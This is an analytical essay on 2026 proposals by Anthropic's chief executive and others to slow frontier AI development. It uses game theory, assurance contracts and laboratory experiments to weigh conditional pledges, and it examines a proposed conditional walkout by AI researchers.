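Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier and described what Anthropic would do in the meantime. Parekh lists the law's five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed outside testers could block training as well as release. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

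The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei proposed an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though its staff can still use it for safety and security work.

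Another voluntary step was to delay the next model's pretraining (its initial training) by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No security incident prompted the decision. Johnson reported that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

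Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the company has better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, after dozens had already moved from the teams that make its models more capable.

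Together, these steps restrain release, internal use and training, and none depends on a rival doing the same. But Amodei called them experiments rather than permanent commitments and wrote only that Anthropic hoped to formalise them over time, so the company can end any of them without breaking a promise.

No other developer is known to have adopted a matching wait or delay in response. According to Lotz, OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day the essay appeared. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". OpenAI's training pause in August doesn't count as a match, because it came before either essay and was a response to the company's own problems.

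### The condition Amodei set in December

On 6 December, Amodei opposed a full pause by Anthropic alone or by the American industry alone, but supported a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He called the chances of this "very low" and thought such a pause would be especially hard to sustain for long, but said "we should try". He considered a global slowdown more realistic, which would combine regulation in democracies, measures to hold China back, and limited negotiated restraint.

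The single condition reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz 2026) has three parts: the pause must be global, it must include China, and others must be able to verify it. If each part independently had a 30 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be under 3 percent. The parts are surely not independent, since a global pause would have to include China, but adding requirements to an offer still makes a developer less likely to have to act on it.

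A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A verified pause that included them would remove that worry, which helps reconcile the two statements. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would remain. He also wrote in November that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, it would stop. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would decide when its belief had changed.

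The June offer covered slowing as well as pausing and required only developers near the frontier to join, while the December statement covered only a pause and required the whole world to take part. To tell whether Anthropic would hold back if its rivals did, readers need to know which of these is on offer.

### What each statement commits anyone to

The following table sets out the terms of each statement or act. "Open" means that the terms described above leave the point undecided.

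| Statement or act | Conduct promised | Condition | Who must join | Who judges | Duration | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davos panel, January | None; support for a slower pace | Coordination | Open | Open | Open | None |
| Anthropic Institute, June | Expects to slow or pause | Others verifiably do so | Developers near the frontier | Open | Open | None |
| Employees' statement, July | None; asks for tools to slow AI | None | US government and other countries | Open | Open | None |
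| Amodei's first step, September | Access for outside evaluators | None | Nobody | The evaluators report | Ongoing | None |
| Amodei's second step, September | Common standards and limits on pace | Agreement, with government support | Frontier developers in democracies | Outside evaluators | Open | Open |
| Rivals' replies, September | None known beyond support | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |
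| White House accord, September | Controls, audits and board oversight | None | Six companies signed | Each company's auditors and board | Open | None in law |
| Anthropic's wait, November | New model not used to improve later ones | None | Nobody | Anthropic | 14 days per model | None |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Next model's training starts later | None | Nobody | Anthropic | At least six weeks | None |
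| Anthropic's release pause, November | No general release of new frontier models | None | Nobody | Anthropic | Until classifiers improve | None |
| Proposed legal wait, November | Same restriction as Anthropic's own wait | A law passes | Companies at or near the frontier | A qualified agency | 60 to 90 days at first | Open |
| Amodei on a pause, December | Support for pausing | Global and verifiable | All countries, including China | Open | Open | None |

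The June sentence and the December statement are offers. The employees' statement and the proposed law are requests to government, and Amodei's September plan combines a request, an offer and a unilateral act. The other measures Anthropic adopted for itself are unilateral. The accord is closest to a common pledge, but its only stated obligation is moral.

None of these offers is an assurance contract, which takes effect once certain parties, or a set number of them, have signed, and then binds them without a further decision. The accord has signatures but no restraint and no activation threshold. Anthropic's June sentence has a condition about rivals but gives them no way to accept it. If Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had all told Anthropic in June that they were slowing down, Anthropic would still have had to decide whether they had slowed enough and whether to do what it had said it would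 expect to do.

In the year's statements, Anthropic accepted only a small restraint without conditions and made larger restraint depend on a law, a common agreement or the participation of the whole world. The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. A company that fears falling behind would likely act this way, whether or not it is sincere.

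### Whether the companies could simply stop

Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, objected that companies worried about the pace of AI could simply stop. He is right in the sense that no law requires Anthropic to train its next model, and the company's own delay shows that it can postpone one.

The companies reply that the race would continue if one of them stopped alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on the employees' statement in a personal capacity, wrote that going slower would give everyone much-needed time, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Amodei adds that leaving the field could result in authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI.

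This disagreement became a public debate in November under the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The mathematician Olle Häggström lists the main contributions in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The writer Scott Alexander argued against the idea. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticised his argument, and Häggström sides with them. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

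In the earlier five-developer example, a developer that stops alone loses 6, but its rivals gain 16 between them, so the group is 10 better off. With these payoffs, Häggström's moral argument holds even if nobody follows, although a company that cares only about its own payoff would reject it. But if a single dangerous release is enough to do all the damage, stopping alone helps nobody.

Raising awareness could change the result. Suppose a developer that stops has a chance *q* of prompting a general halt, worth 10 to each developer, and otherwise stops alone and gets −6. Its expected payoff is 10*q* − 6(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* exceeds 37.5 percent. A company may well think its chances are lower. But a developer that takes a smaller step loses less if rivals don't follow, so the step needs a smaller chance of being copied to be worthwhile. Sinofsky's objection is therefore hard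 to dismiss completely, because even a developer that is right not to stop has to explain why it can't slow down more than it has.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that if the companies want a slower pace, they should adopt one without waiting for government. Amodei replies that they cannot lawfully do some of this together without government support. That only partly answers the objection, because antitrust problems arise when competitors agree with one another, and each company can decide by itself to wait 60 days before using a new model in research. Anthropic came close to accepting this point with its November steps, which it took without a law or a partner.

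### How much a 14-day wait slows anything

Häggström argues that the 14-day wait is far too short to matter. He makes what he considers a generous assumption, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits would then delay that point by only 84 days. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he thinks he should have said that the car slows only to 85.

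Even 84 days is an upper limit on the delay those waits would cause, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during them. Anthropic's rule keeps only the new model out of capabilities research, so researchers can keep working with the previous one. If the new model would make research 1.25 times as fast, 14 days with the old model would achieve as much as 11.2 days with the new one, and the company would lose 2.8 days.

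| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 2.8 | 12 | 18 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| Five times as fast | 11.2 | 48 | 72 |

A wait that sets the company back 2.8 days per generation delays it by about 17 days over six generations. If safety tests already keep a new model out of research for its first two weeks, the wait adds no delay. The wait causes a longer delay as models become better at research, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down.

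Amodei hoped in September to gain a year or two. If every wait ran its full length, 14-day waits would take 26 generations to add up to a year, while waits of 60 to 90 days would take about four to six. Fourteen days is therefore far too short by Amodei's own standard, and he called it a first small step and an experiment.

A reasonable argument for a small experiment is that it forces a company to decide which models advance the frontier, which research improves capabilities, and how to keep staff from using the model for that research. A law with a 90-day wait would require answers to the same questions. The rule also gives Anthropic's safety researchers a two-week head start on colleagues who build more capable models, because the company can use the new model for safety work immediately.

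The delay to pretraining is a more serious sacrifice. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. The developer may lose less than that, since it can prepare data, test ideas and improve existing models during the delay. Häggström's stronger point is that Amodei wants waits of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. A conditional pledge is meant to solve this problem, but Anthropic has not yet offered one for the longer wait.

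### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the September plan on different grounds. He thinks the AI industry should not regulate itself. He grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes, but argues that the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which would have rivals adopt practices it already follows, and that the company will revise the proposals when they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf argues that monitoring works only with the force of government behind it, and that otherwise the industry ends up capturing its monitors, including any evaluators it invites in.

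Twelve days later, the White House accord gave Karpf some support. The president endorsed voluntary controls and told the companies to police themselves.

Amodei answers part of the criticism in his second essay. Under the law he proposes, companies would no longer set their own pace, because government testers or licensed outside testers could block a model and an agency could lengthen the wait. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei also says states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies should remain liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that only wanted protection from competition and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for these terms.

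The answer does not cover the period before such a law exists, when Anthropic itself decides whether its model advances the frontier, whether its security is good enough to resume pretraining, and whether its classifiers are good enough to resume releases. The steps have some value to anyone who trusts the company, but less to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because Anthropic could reverse all of them on its own.

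### Whether conditional offers are cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. An offer to slow down if everyone else does is a natural example. The developer looks responsible immediately but has to slow down only if all its rivals agree, which is unlikely. Suppose slowing down would cost a company $5 billion and there is a 2 percent chance that all its rivals agree. Even a company certain to keep its word would expect to lose only $100 million on average. A company that intends to find an excuse would lose nothing apart from any damage to its reputation.

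Such an offer can still be informative if developers have no reason to lie. In the assurance version of the five-developer example, a developer that plans to release gets 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gains 4 for each rival that holds back, so it would benefit from praising restraint in public. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to discount what it says.

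How much rivals should discount an offer to slow down depends on how many insincere developers would make the same offer. Suppose a rival initially sees an even chance that a developer is sincere. Sincere developers always make the offer, and 90 percent of insincere ones make it too, because it requires no sacrifice. Hearing the offer then raises the chance of sincerity from 50 to only about 53 percent, so the offer alone hardly helps. Now suppose the developer takes a step that does require a sacrifice, and that every sincere developer would take but only 20 percent of insincere ones would. The chance of sincerity rises to 83 percent, just short of the 84 percent confidence in each rival that a developer needed before holding in the assurance game.

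Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for the way one company's actions can influence others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This needs no contract, and it gives companies a commercial reason to copy Anthropic. But Mowshowitz notes that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. The approach also seems better suited to publishing safety research or adding a safeguard than to slowing down, because a company can do the first two without falling behind.

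Anthropic's November steps are better evidence of sincerity than its offers, because they used up time. How much they cost the company is less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, while criticism from the AI safety community was mounting. Parekh puts the rise at about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, after the price fell below the $83 offering price the week before. Investors may have thought that the delay was too short to matter, that better security was worth the wait, or that the proposed law would favour Anthropic. Because the company gained market value when it announced these steps, they don't show that it would accept a loss.

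Rivals also can't easily check the 14-day wait, because it concerns internal use. If they learn about a new model only months later, the wait will already be over.

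## How separate conditions combine into one binding pledge

In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down if the other frontier developers verifiably did. If every frontier developer made the same offer, probably none of them would slow down, because each would be waiting for the others to go first.

The campaign group Stop the AI Race had already asked the companies for a promise of this kind. SFist (2026) reported in March that the group was planning rallies outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its only demand was that every chief executive publicly commit to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same". If they had all agreed, the promises alone would not have determined whether the companies paused. They would all have kept their word by pausing, but also by carrying on, because no company would have seen the others pause.

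### Signing instead of waiting

An assurance contract removes the deadlock by making each developer's obligation depend on the others' signatures instead of their conduct. For example, five developers might each sign a text that commits them to hold back their systems once all five have signed. The first to sign takes no risk, because it can keep releasing systems until the fifth signature arrives. All five obligations then begin at the same moment, even if the signatures are weeks apart.

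*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site that charges a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding goal. The paper also suggests that AI agents might one day run AI companies and agree not to build systems above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, so long as others do the same. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out its own terms, could collect such commitments. But it can check only what it has a reliable digital connection to, so it could confirm that five companies had signed but not that they had stopped training.

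Even a perfect count of signatures solves only part of the problem. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates two reasons people fail to cooperate. He imagines a town that must build a dike to keep out a flood. A resident who helps while the others stay home wastes effort worth 100. If the others build the dike, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home.

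Suppose the mayor starts work only if enough residents turn up. Nobody can then waste effort on a dike that is bound to fail, which removes the loss of 100. But a resident who expects enough others to come is still 50 better off staying at home. The mayor can remove that advantage too by requiring every resident to take part, because then a single absence means there is no dike. An assurance contract therefore protects signatories from acting alone whatever its activation threshold, but it prevents free-riding only when the pledge would fail if any one signature were missing.

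### Finding the largest group that will hold

Developers may not agree on how many signatures are enough. They don't have to, because each can state its own condition and a neutral party can work out whom the conditions bind:

1. Start with every developer that is willing to sign on some terms.
2. Remove each one whose condition fails, given who else is still in the group.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nobody.

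Suppose developers A and B each require two others, C requires three, D requires four, and E refuses on any terms.

| Round | Still in the group | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | D | Needs four others, has three |
| 2 | A, B, C | C | Needs three others, has two |
| 3 | A, B | A and B | Each needs two others, has one |

The pledge binds nobody, although four of the five developers were willing to sign. If C asks for two others instead of three, the procedure stops after removing D. The pledge then binds A, B and C, because each has the two partners it asked for.

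The procedure finds the largest group of developers whose conditions all hold, provided that extra signatories can't make a condition fail. If every member of a group is satisfied with the others, they all remain satisfied when more developers are present, so the procedure never removes them. A developer that would sign only if a particular rival stayed out would violate this requirement, and the parties would need another way to choose between the possible groups.

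The same conditions produce the deadlock if the group starts empty. A looks for two developers already holding back and finds none, and neither does anyone else, so nobody joins. The contract avoids this by starting with every willing developer in the group.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) turns this rule into a general way to fund things that benefit everyone. Each participant states the smallest number of contributors, including itself, that it requires before it will contribute. The mechanism then selects the largest group whose members' conditions are all met. An example in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* (Reischmann, 2015) matches the case in which C asks for two. Three participants each need two others, one needs four others, and one refuses, so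 the first three contribute.

### What condition a developer should state

In the five-developer example, a developer that holds back its system loses 2 if one other developer does the same and gains 2 if two others do. Each developer should therefore agree to hold back only if at least two others do.

In a larger group, a condition can also be too generous. Suppose A, B, C and D all hold and get 6 each. A and B each require three others to hold, while C and D each require only two. If A relaxes its condition to two, B can withdraw without ending the pledge. B's payoff then rises from 6 to 12, and A's falls from 6 to 2. Reischmann calls a statement like A's new one exploitable. A safer rule is for each member to require exactly as many partners as it already has. Anyone who withdrew from the group of four would then dissolve it and end up with 0.

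However, a developer can gain by demanding too much. In the original list, where C wants three others and D wants four, either could make the pledge bind by lowering its demand. If D lowered its demand to three, the pledge would bind A, B, C and D, and each would get 6. If C lowered its demand to two, C would get 2 and D, left outside, would get 12. C has good reason to lower its demand because it gets nothing if neither does, so D has good reason to wait. D can look willing by insisting on a condition that E's refusal has made impossible, and still collect an outsider's payoff. Its rivals would find it hard to tell this tactic from a sincere fear of competing with E.

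### How many signatures to require

A contract with one activation threshold for everyone prevents this kind of bargaining, but someone has to choose the threshold. The next table uses the same payoffs and assumes that every developer outside the pledge releases its system.

| Signatures required | Payoff to each member if exactly that many sign | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all five | Refusals the pledge can survive |
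|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | No outsiders | 50 | 0 |

If the contract requires all five developers to sign, a developer never does worse by signing than by refusing. If the other four have signed, its signature raises its payoff from 0 to 10. If any of them has refused, the pledge is void and it gets 0 either way. But a single refusal, for whatever reason, keeps the pledge from binding anyone.

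With a threshold of three, the pledge still takes effect if two developers refuse. But members get 2 each while outsiders get 12, so every developer would prefer to stay out and have three others sign. A developer gains 2 by signing if exactly two others sign, but loses 6 if three or four others do.

How much this matters depends on whether the developers can agree on who signs. Suppose they can't, and each signs with the same probability *s*, chosen so that signing and refusing have the same average payoff. With four signatures required, a developer gains 6 by signing if exactly three of its rivals sign and loses 6 if all four do. These two events must therefore be equally likely, so 4*s*³(1 − *s*) = *s*⁴, which gives *s* = 0.8. At least four of the five then sign about 74 percent of the time. With three required, the same method gives *s* = 0.31, and the pledge takes effect only 18 percent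 of the time. The average payoff to each developer is about 1.1 with a threshold of three and 6.6 with a threshold of four, compared with 10 if all five are required and all sign.

Lowering the threshold can therefore make a pledge less likely to take effect, because each developer has more reason to rely on others to sign. But lowering it from five to four helps if one developer, E, will never sign. A threshold of five can then never be met. A threshold of four requires every willing developer, so signing is never worse than refusing, and all four can get 6. With a threshold of three, the four willing developers each sign half the time, so the pledge takes effect 31 percent of the time and they average 1.5.

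The best threshold in this example is the number of developers that would sign if the pledge depended on them. Nobody knows this number in advance, and the developers have reason to hide it. The pledge fails if the threshold is even one too high, and every developer has an excuse not to sign if it is one too low.

The organisers could ask for five signatures first and accept four if that failed. But a developer that is confident its four rivals would go ahead with the pledge without it gets a payoff of 16 by refusing in the first round, compared with 10 if it signs. If a single dangerous release is enough to do all the damage, the contract must cover every developer able to make one.

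### Counting companies, names or market share

A threshold of three signatures counts every developer equally. Suppose A has 35 percent of the market, B 25, C 20, D 15 and E 5. C, D and E could meet the threshold with only 40 percent of the market between them. A and B would remain free to take their customers, so C, D and E might well refuse to be bound on those terms.

The contract could instead name the companies that must sign. If it requires A, B and any one other company, neither A nor B can benefit from the others' restraint without signing, because the pledge takes effect only if both sign. But this also gives each named company a veto, which it can use to demand easier terms. The list can also go out of date if a new developer reaches the frontier after the others have signed.

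A threshold based on market share doesn't need a list. If signatories must together have at least 70 percent of the market, A's signature is essential, since the other four have only 65 percent between them. A and any two of B, C and D are enough. E's signature never affects whether the threshold is met, so E can stay out without putting the pledge at risk.

The drafters would have to decide what to measure. Share of sales is a sensible basis for a pledge about releases, because signatories fear losing customers. But if the pledge covers training or internal use, a company with few customers and a very large stock of chips could stay outside and overtake everyone who signed. Share of computing power is a better measure for that kind of pledge, though outsiders know less about it. Whatever the measure, an adjudicator would have to calculate the shares on a fixed date, or a company close to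 the threshold could argue that the pledge had never taken effect.

### Whether a pledge that nobody signs is a serious risk

A pledge that binds only if every developer signs removes the incentive to free-ride, but it doesn't guarantee that they will sign. If each developer expects another to refuse, none gains by signing, so nobody signing is also an equilibrium. Economists have disagreed about how seriously to take this outcome.

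In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) argue that the outcome in which nobody contributes is fragile. In their model, neighbours offer money for a streetlight. A collector builds it if the offers cover the cost and returns the money if they don't. Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. If neither offers anything, neither can do better alone, because that would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.6 to them.

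But no sensible neighbour offers more than 0.6, so each can work out that an offer below 0.4 will never complete the sum. An offer between 0.4 and 0.6 might complete it, and the collector returns the money if it doesn't. Offering nothing is therefore pointless, and once both neighbours see this, the light gets built. Bagnoli and Lipman prove more generally that if players avoid pointless strategies and allow for one another's small mistakes, the game produces exactly those outcomes that no group of players could improve on by acting on its own.

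Their proof assumes that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else, which they call a very strong assumption. Small doubts about these values make little difference in the simple case. With larger doubts, each person may offer too little in the hope that others will make up the rest. AI developers have large doubts, since they don't know how dangerous their rivals think AI is or how much those rivals would lose from a delay.

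Tabarrok is more worried about failure. If success requires everyone, one person's mistake can make the project fail. He also notes that agreeing usually takes some effort, even if it is only a walk to the town hall, so people who expect the project to fail have a reason not to agree. Their refusal then guarantees that it fails. He proposes paying a refund bonus to those who agreed if too few others do.

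The effort of signing matters less to developers than the risk of holding back alone. Suppose legal work and board attention lower each developer's payoff by 0.5, whether or not the pledge takes effect. In the five-developer example, signing is worthwhile if there is more than a 5 percent chance that all four rivals will sign. If they decide independently, a developer needs about 47 percent confidence in each rival, compared with 84 percent in the assurance game without a contract. The contract makes cooperation much easier to start, but developers still need some confidence that the others will join.

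### All-or-nothing terms

Bagnoli and Lipman also show that free-riding returns when a shortfall only makes the project smaller. Suppose two neighbours could fund one or two streetlights. Each values the first at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth building, but at least one neighbour must pay more than 1 towards them. If that neighbour pays 1 less, the remaining 1.3 still covers the first light, so the neighbour saves 1 and loses only the second light, worth 0.7 to them.

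A pledge in which every extra signature triggered a little more restraint would have the same weakness. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by taking one step at a time, with an all-or-nothing decision at each. Developers could first sign a contract under which all of them wait 14 days before using a new model for research, as Anthropic already does. A second contract, which every developer would also have to sign, could then extend the wait to 60 days. If any developer refused to sign the second contract, the 14-day wait would stay in force.

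Reischmann identifies another way a group can get stuck at a low level of contribution. Suppose five people each contribute a tenth of what they could, on condition that the others do the same. Nobody can raise the level alone, because offering more only increases that person's own contribution, and demanding more from the others ends the deal. Reischmann's solution lets each person make two conditional offers at once. A developer could offer to wait 14 days if all its rivals do, and 60 days if all of them will accept 60. The second offer would take effect only if everyone made it, so the developer could try for the longer wait without endangering the shorter one.

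### What students did in the laboratory

The conditional contribution mechanism has performed well in the laboratory. Reischmann's thesis describes an experiment at Heidelberg University with 195 participants, mainly students, in fixed groups of five. In each of 20 rounds, every participant had 10 points to keep or put into a common project. Each contribution gave every member of the group 6 points, so the contributor lost 4 points and the other four gained 24 in total. In some groups, participants could only contribute or refuse. In others, they could also state how many fellow members had to contribute before they would.

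| What participants knew | Contributing in the last ten rounds, with conditions | Contributing in the last ten rounds, without conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gained equally from the project | 93% | 60% |
| Each person had a 20 percent chance of gaining nothing from it | 81% | 53% |

The rates in the second row count only people who stood to gain. The others had no reason to contribute and almost never did.

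In the early rounds, contributions were about the same with and without conditions. Contributions then fell in groups without conditions, while groups with conditions learned to coordinate. In the last four rounds, four or five members contributed in every group that had conditions and knew that all its members gained.

When participants didn't know who gained, the mechanism broke down near the end. Some people tried to free-ride on groups whose conditions didn't allow it, and all contributions in those groups stopped. Reischmann attributes this partly to mistakes in a more complicated game.

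Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012) tested the choice of threshold directly in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*. They put 196 students at the University of Hamburg into groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, each student had 20 units of money and could join a pledge to contribute all of it. Each unit contributed gave every member of the group 0.4 units, the same rate of return as in the five-developer example. If enough students joined, the software contributed all the money of those who joined, and the others were free to choose what to contribute. If too few joined, everyone was free to choose.

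| Signatures required | Pledge took effect | With all four | With three | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | 57% | Not allowed | 13.6 |
| At least three | 44% | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three if that failed | 53% | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

Lowering the threshold to three did not help more pledges take effect, as the difference between 57 and 44 percent could have been due to chance. Average contributions fell, however, by too much to attribute to chance. Students were less willing to join when the group could manage without them, and outsiders to a three-member pledge contributed only 2.5 units on average. Even students who stayed out under the three-signature rule earned less on average (27.1) than the average for everyone under the four-signature rule (28.2).

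The fallback rule did better than a threshold of three, probably because most of its pledges formed at the first attempt. If that attempt failed, groups were less likely to form a pledge than groups that needed only three signatures from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that students took the failure as a sign that someone intended to free-ride.

With the students' payoffs, the calculation used earlier for developers predicts a success rate of 100 percent for a threshold of four and 31 percent for a threshold of three. The actual rates were 57 and 44 percent, so requiring everyone to join was still the better rule, but by much less than predicted. It failed in 43 percent of cases even though nobody could lose money by joining, so Tabarrok's worry about pledges that nobody completes seems justified. If students joined independently of one another, each must have joined about 87 percent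 of the time to produce the 57 percent success rate. At that rate, a pledge that needed five signatures would take effect half the time, and one that needed seven would take effect 37 percent of the time.

Other evidence is less favourable to thresholds of any kind. In *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010) report an experiment in which participants played only once. Participants often failed to coordinate, and thresholds imposed from outside were useless at best and often made matters worse. The Heidelberg groups may have done much better because they could learn over many rounds.

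### From students to AI companies

Students at Heidelberg earned about €11.55 each and those at Hamburg about €13, while a frontier developer could lose billions by holding back. Higher stakes might make companies think harder about the terms, but they also give them more reason to look for a way out of the pledge.

Both experiments also left out problems that developers would face. In both, software collected every promised contribution, so nobody could break a pledge. The Hamburg students all had the same payoffs and knew it. An outsider earned more than the members but could not drive them out of business or build a lasting lead. Gerber and colleagues expect their basic findings to hold in more complex settings, though they hesitate to draw bold policy conclusions from a small experiment.

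Companies may have it easier than the Hamburg students in one respect. The students didn't know who was in their group, but the heads of AI companies know one another and can talk before they sign, within the limits of antitrust law. Reischmann argues that talking should work especially well when offers are conditional, since nobody gains by misleading the others about the condition they plan to state. He also suggests that people making a one-time decision could get some of the benefits of repetition by playing five trial rounds and using the best result. Developers could do something similar by exchanging non-binding drafts of their conditions, running the elimination procedure on each set and revising their demands before they sign.

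Groups also varied widely around these averages. Under the three-signature rule at Hamburg, one group of four formed a complete pledge in six of the ten rounds, and another never formed any pledge. An experiment can show which rules help or hurt a typical group, but there is only one group of frontier developers, and an experiment can't show how likely those particular companies are to sign.

The students' behaviour in the Hamburg study did not support the idea that a lower threshold makes a pledge easier to start. This may be the most useful finding for developers. The Heidelberg results with uncertain gains are also relevant, because some AI companies may see no benefit in restraint. Conditional offers still helped when gains were uncertain, although cooperation broke down in more groups.

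### A conditional walkout by researchers

The people who build AI systems could also make a conditional pledge without their employers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online in May 2026, asks whether they would. Each signatory would agree to stop work on model capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier developer signed. The post leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists seven frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

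Signatories could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research. The idea drew partly on a moratorium by synthetic biologists on mirror life, organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

The trigger combines a headcount with a list of named parties. Requiring *N* people at every company means no employer would lose staff while its rivals kept theirs, which answers the objection that a walkout would only help a competitor. But it gives the staff of each company a veto. If each of the seven companies had an independent 70 percent chance of reaching *N*, the chance of all seven reaching it would be only 8 percent. Without the two Chinese companies, it would be 17 percent. The post asks whether a version without Chinese researchers would be worthwhile, and whether Western researchers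 would still sign it.

An *N* of 100 might also be a large share of a small developer's research staff but a small share of Google DeepMind's. Setting the threshold as a percentage of each company's researchers would spread the disruption more evenly, though the organisers would need to know how many researchers each company had. The elimination procedure could also let people state their own numbers, so someone who wanted 500 colleagues at each company would not have to agree on a number with someone content with 50.

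People would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. A secure website would keep the names confidential unless the trigger was reached, but would publish the number of signatories at each company without identifying the companies. The post's example is 27 at one, 98 at another and 125 at a third. With *N* set at 100, two of these companies would block the walkout, and outsiders could not tell which.

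The published counts would let signatories prepare as the trigger approached, but they would also show other researchers when their signatures were no longer needed. Once a company had 100 signatories, another researcher there could keep working for a salary and still benefit from the slowdown. A partial threshold allows this free-riding, which would make a walkout much larger than *N* less likely.

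Secrecy may be the hardest part. The organisers would have to confirm that each person worked at a frontier developer without alerting the employer, and by the post's own account there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A leak would give companies a list of employees who had offered to walk out. The site would also have to let people withdraw, particularly when they changed jobs, or the count would include people who could no longer take part.

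Signatories would risk their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Those on H-1B visas, which tie foreign workers to an American employer, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if dismissed. Researchers in China could face consequences beyond losing a job. The proposal is weaker than an assurance contract on enforcement because it includes no penalty for someone who signs and then stays at work. The main pressure to comply would come from the publication of the names.

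How much a walkout would slow AI is also uncertain. One commenter on the post thought progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The reply was that companies were generally thought to still need their researchers, but that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer. AI agents do a growing share of this work, so a walkout may slow development less the longer it takes to organise. The commenter also estimated that some less careful developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI as well.

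The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July statement, give some idea of how many are concerned. A copy of the list from the day it appeared has 1,134 entries, of which 267 are anonymous. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, though the statement was a request to the government that Fortune (2026) described as notably careful and slightly vague. Fewer people would presumably promise to stop work, and a large total would not be enough if one company fell short.

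That autumn, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on the public to walk out on 20 October. People know when to act if the date is fixed, but without a threshold they have no assurance that enough others will.

The person who proposed the researchers' pledge could not lead it and offered the idea to anyone who wanted to take it up. No organisation is publicly known to have done so. The first step would be a survey asking employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why not. The answers could help the organisers choose *N*, since nobody yet knows how many researchers at each company would sign. The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or research institute as a partner.

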